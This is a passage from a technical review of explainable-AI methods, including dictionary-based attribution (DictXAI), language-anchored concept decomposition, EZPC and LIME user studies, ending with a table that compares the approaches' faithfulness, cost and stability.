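Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from a pen stroke and 0.2 from the residual. If the pixel's share is 4, the stroke gets 3 and the residual gets 1. Readers should see the residual's total, because it measures how much of the prediction no named atom accounts for. But if two atoms nearly cancel at a pixel, the pixel's value x_i is close to zero and the atoms' shares become huge. The paper suggests more robust variants of LRP to improve stability.

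The paper also shows that small changes to the input have a limited effect on the output's sensitivity to each coefficient if the black box's gradient changes smoothly. With a lasso, the coefficients also change gradually when the code is unique, but with OMP they can change abruptly when two atoms are nearly tied for selection.

One test used handwritten digits with a watermark on every training picture of a 6, so a network could recognise a 6 by its watermark. The experimenters ranked the atoms by how much their heatmaps overlapped with the watermark, deleted the highest-ranked ones from the training pictures and trained a new network. They tested it on pictures in which the watermark was equally common for all digits. For three kinds of watermark, the best results were 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 points below those of a network trained on clean pictures. This required removing 1.0 to 5.8 per cent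 of the atoms, compared with 5.7 to 9.6 per cent of the pixels for plain LRP. Four other methods did no better than the untreated network on the two more spread-out watermarks.

These results show that atoms can separate a watermark cleanly from a digit, but not that a person would have found the watermark, because the ranking relied on a mask marking its exact position. The dictionary was also learned from the watermarked pictures, so it could include atoms for the watermark.

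The test on heart recordings is more convincing. A network classified the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, as narrow (at most 85 milliseconds) or wide (at least 105) with 95 per cent accuracy. Plain LRP only highlighted the tall parts of the recording. DictXAI used 300,000 waveforms of known width and position, and OMP selected 150 of them for each ten-second recording. The results, averaged over 200 recordings per class, suggested that the network detects wide complexes and outputs "narrow" when it detects none.

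If that is right, noise that hides a wide complex should make the network more likely to predict "narrow". Moderate noise did this, though extreme noise reversed the effect. Few explanations in this field have led to a testable prediction. The effect also matters medically, because a noisy recording from a wearable device could make a patient with a conduction problem look healthy.

The atoms in the last test were measured spectra of 23 kinds of microbe, so their names are trustworthy, as with other measured spectra. The black box was a formula for how similar two microbe mixtures are. Without filtering, much of the similarity came from microbes that weren't in both mixtures, but after filtering, almost all of it came from microbes that were.

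Photographs are harder because "spotted fur" can appear anywhere, at any size and in any light, so no single pattern of pixels represents it. DictXAI also needs inputs of a fixed size, which rules out raw text for now. According to the paper, the number of atoms needed can grow exponentially with the dimensions of the input.

### Language-Anchored Decomposition and EZPC

Akash and colleagues keep the black box but look for concepts inside it. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), reverses the usual order by fixing the coefficients before finding the atoms. For each class, a language model writes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each part of each training picture. With these scores as the matrix S, LAD finds a non-negative matrix W for which

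A ≈ S Wᵀ

where A contains the network's activations at the same places. Each column of W is then an atom with a name. For a new picture, LAD computes the coefficients from the network's activations by non-negative least squares, without using CLIP.

On 500 ImageNet classes, the network gave the same top answer for the reconstructed activations as for the original ones. This is weak evidence for LAD, since an ordinary factorisation without phrases did equally well. Akash and colleagues then removed the most important concepts and measured how much the prediction worsened. LAD scored 0.902 out of 1, compared with 0.507 for the version without phrases. FACE, a method with unnamed concepts, scored 0.939. On photographs of the retina, LAD led with 0.954 against 0.863.

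Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion scores unreliable because removing a concept can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. The vocabulary is also a weakness because the language model's phrases would probably not include one for a watermark.

EZPC, by contrast, computes its own class scores from concepts without changing CLIP's encoders. It is almost as fast as CLIP alone, taking 5.90 milliseconds per picture compared with 5.77, while SpLiCE takes 339. But as an explanation of CLIP it has the weakness that Rudin describes, because when the two disagree, EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP didn't make. It chose the same class as CLIP for 92.9 per cent of pictures with 100 ImageNet classes, but only 72.4 per cent with all 1,000.

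The concepts that EZPC shows do matter to its own predictions. When Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions, the predicted class changed for 16.9 per cent of pictures, compared with 1.4 per cent when they removed ten at random. For the other 83 per cent, the rest of the 4,751 concepts were enough to keep the prediction the same, so a list of ten leaves out much of what supports a typical prediction.

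The concepts' names are also less reliable. After training, a concept's direction had an average cosine of 0.65 with the embedding of its own phrase, lower than the average of 0.69 between the embeddings of two different phrases. Part of the change may be a shift common to all the directions, but Liang and colleagues kept their refined atoms far closer to the original phrases.

### What people can do with the explanations

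In the best-known study, one of the original tests of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

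The effect is large, but the classifier had one crude fault that was easy to see once highlighted. The students also answered the same questions twice, which may have made them suspect a problem.

Another test, by Ribeiro and colleagues, involved people without such training. It used two classifiers trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on accidental cues, such as the word "Posting" in the headers. It scored 94.0 per cent on the usual test data, against 88.6 for a cleaned-up version, but only 57.3 on new web pages, against 69.0. Most participants picked the better classifier after reading short explanations. If they had gone by the usual test scores, they would have chosen the worse one. Other participants improved the worse classifier by marking irrelevant words for deletion, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds.

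Both results show that a post-hoc explanation can help people find errors even if it isn't exactly right about the model, as long as it points to the fault. A person contesting an individual decision needs a more accurate explanation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can use concepts to predict a model's answer. They gave 125 online participants pictures of scenes and explanations for four possible classes. Most participants ticked the concepts they saw in each picture, and a program added up the matching weights for each class. Others saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

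| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so all the explanations helped, but concepts were barely better than examples and took longer to use. The test favoured concepts, because it included only pictures for which ticking every concept correctly would have led to the right answer. When Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how much accuracy they would gain from longer explanations, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent wanted 64.

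In a sparse-code classifier, the encoder supplies the coefficients, so nobody has to mark which concepts are in a picture to get the score. A reader who wants to check the coefficients still has to do this, and when given 32 concepts, people missed more than 40 per cent of those in the picture. That is a good reason to keep explanations closer to ten atoms than to thirty.

Comparisons between atoms and heatmaps mostly measure which people prefer. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred concepts to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning, and another in which they preferred examples to heatmaps. No study seems to have tested directly whether people who see a sparse-code classifier's atoms are better at predicting its answers or finding its mistakes than people who see heatmaps. The claim that atoms help people more than heatmaps do is therefore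 plausible but unproven.

### The approaches side by side

In the table, "accuracy cost" is the accuracy lost by deploying the method's predictions instead of the black box's. Methods that don't change the black box's predictions lose none. The computing times come from different tasks and machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Approach | Faithfulness to the deployed model | Accuracy cost | Computation | Stability | Vocabulary | Correcting the model |
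|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Approximate, near one input | None | Thousands of model runs; about 10 minutes per image in 2016 | Varies between runs | None, but needs recognisable parts | Delete features and retrain |
| Shapley values | Add up to the output but don't reveal the rule | None | Very slow if exact; fast for tree models | Only sampled values vary between runs | None, but needs meaningful features | Delete features and retrain |
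| Gradient methods | Vary; some fail sanity checks | None | One or a few dozen backward passes | Same result every run | None | Only indirectly, by retraining |
| DictXAI | Output unchanged; its division depends on the code and the post-hoc method | None | One sparse code and one pass through the model | Gradual with a lasso; can jump with OMP | Dictionary of input patterns | Delete atoms from the training data and retrain |
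| Language-Anchored Decomposition | Same top answers; importance of concepts is approximate | None | 0.03 seconds per class, plus about 15 for the phrases | Same named concepts for every picture of a class | 25 phrases per class | No direct way |
| EZPC | Exact for its own scores; matches CLIP's answer for 72 to 93% of pictures | About 5 points on ImageNet | 0.1 milliseconds more than CLIP | Same result every run | Thousands of phrases | Remove a concept's contribution |
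| Sparse-code classifier | Exact from code to score; the embedding stays unexplained | From about 1 point to more than 30, depending on dataset and length | About 0.02 seconds per image for ten atoms | Atoms can switch near ties | Named dictionary | Set an atom's weights to zero, or retrain |
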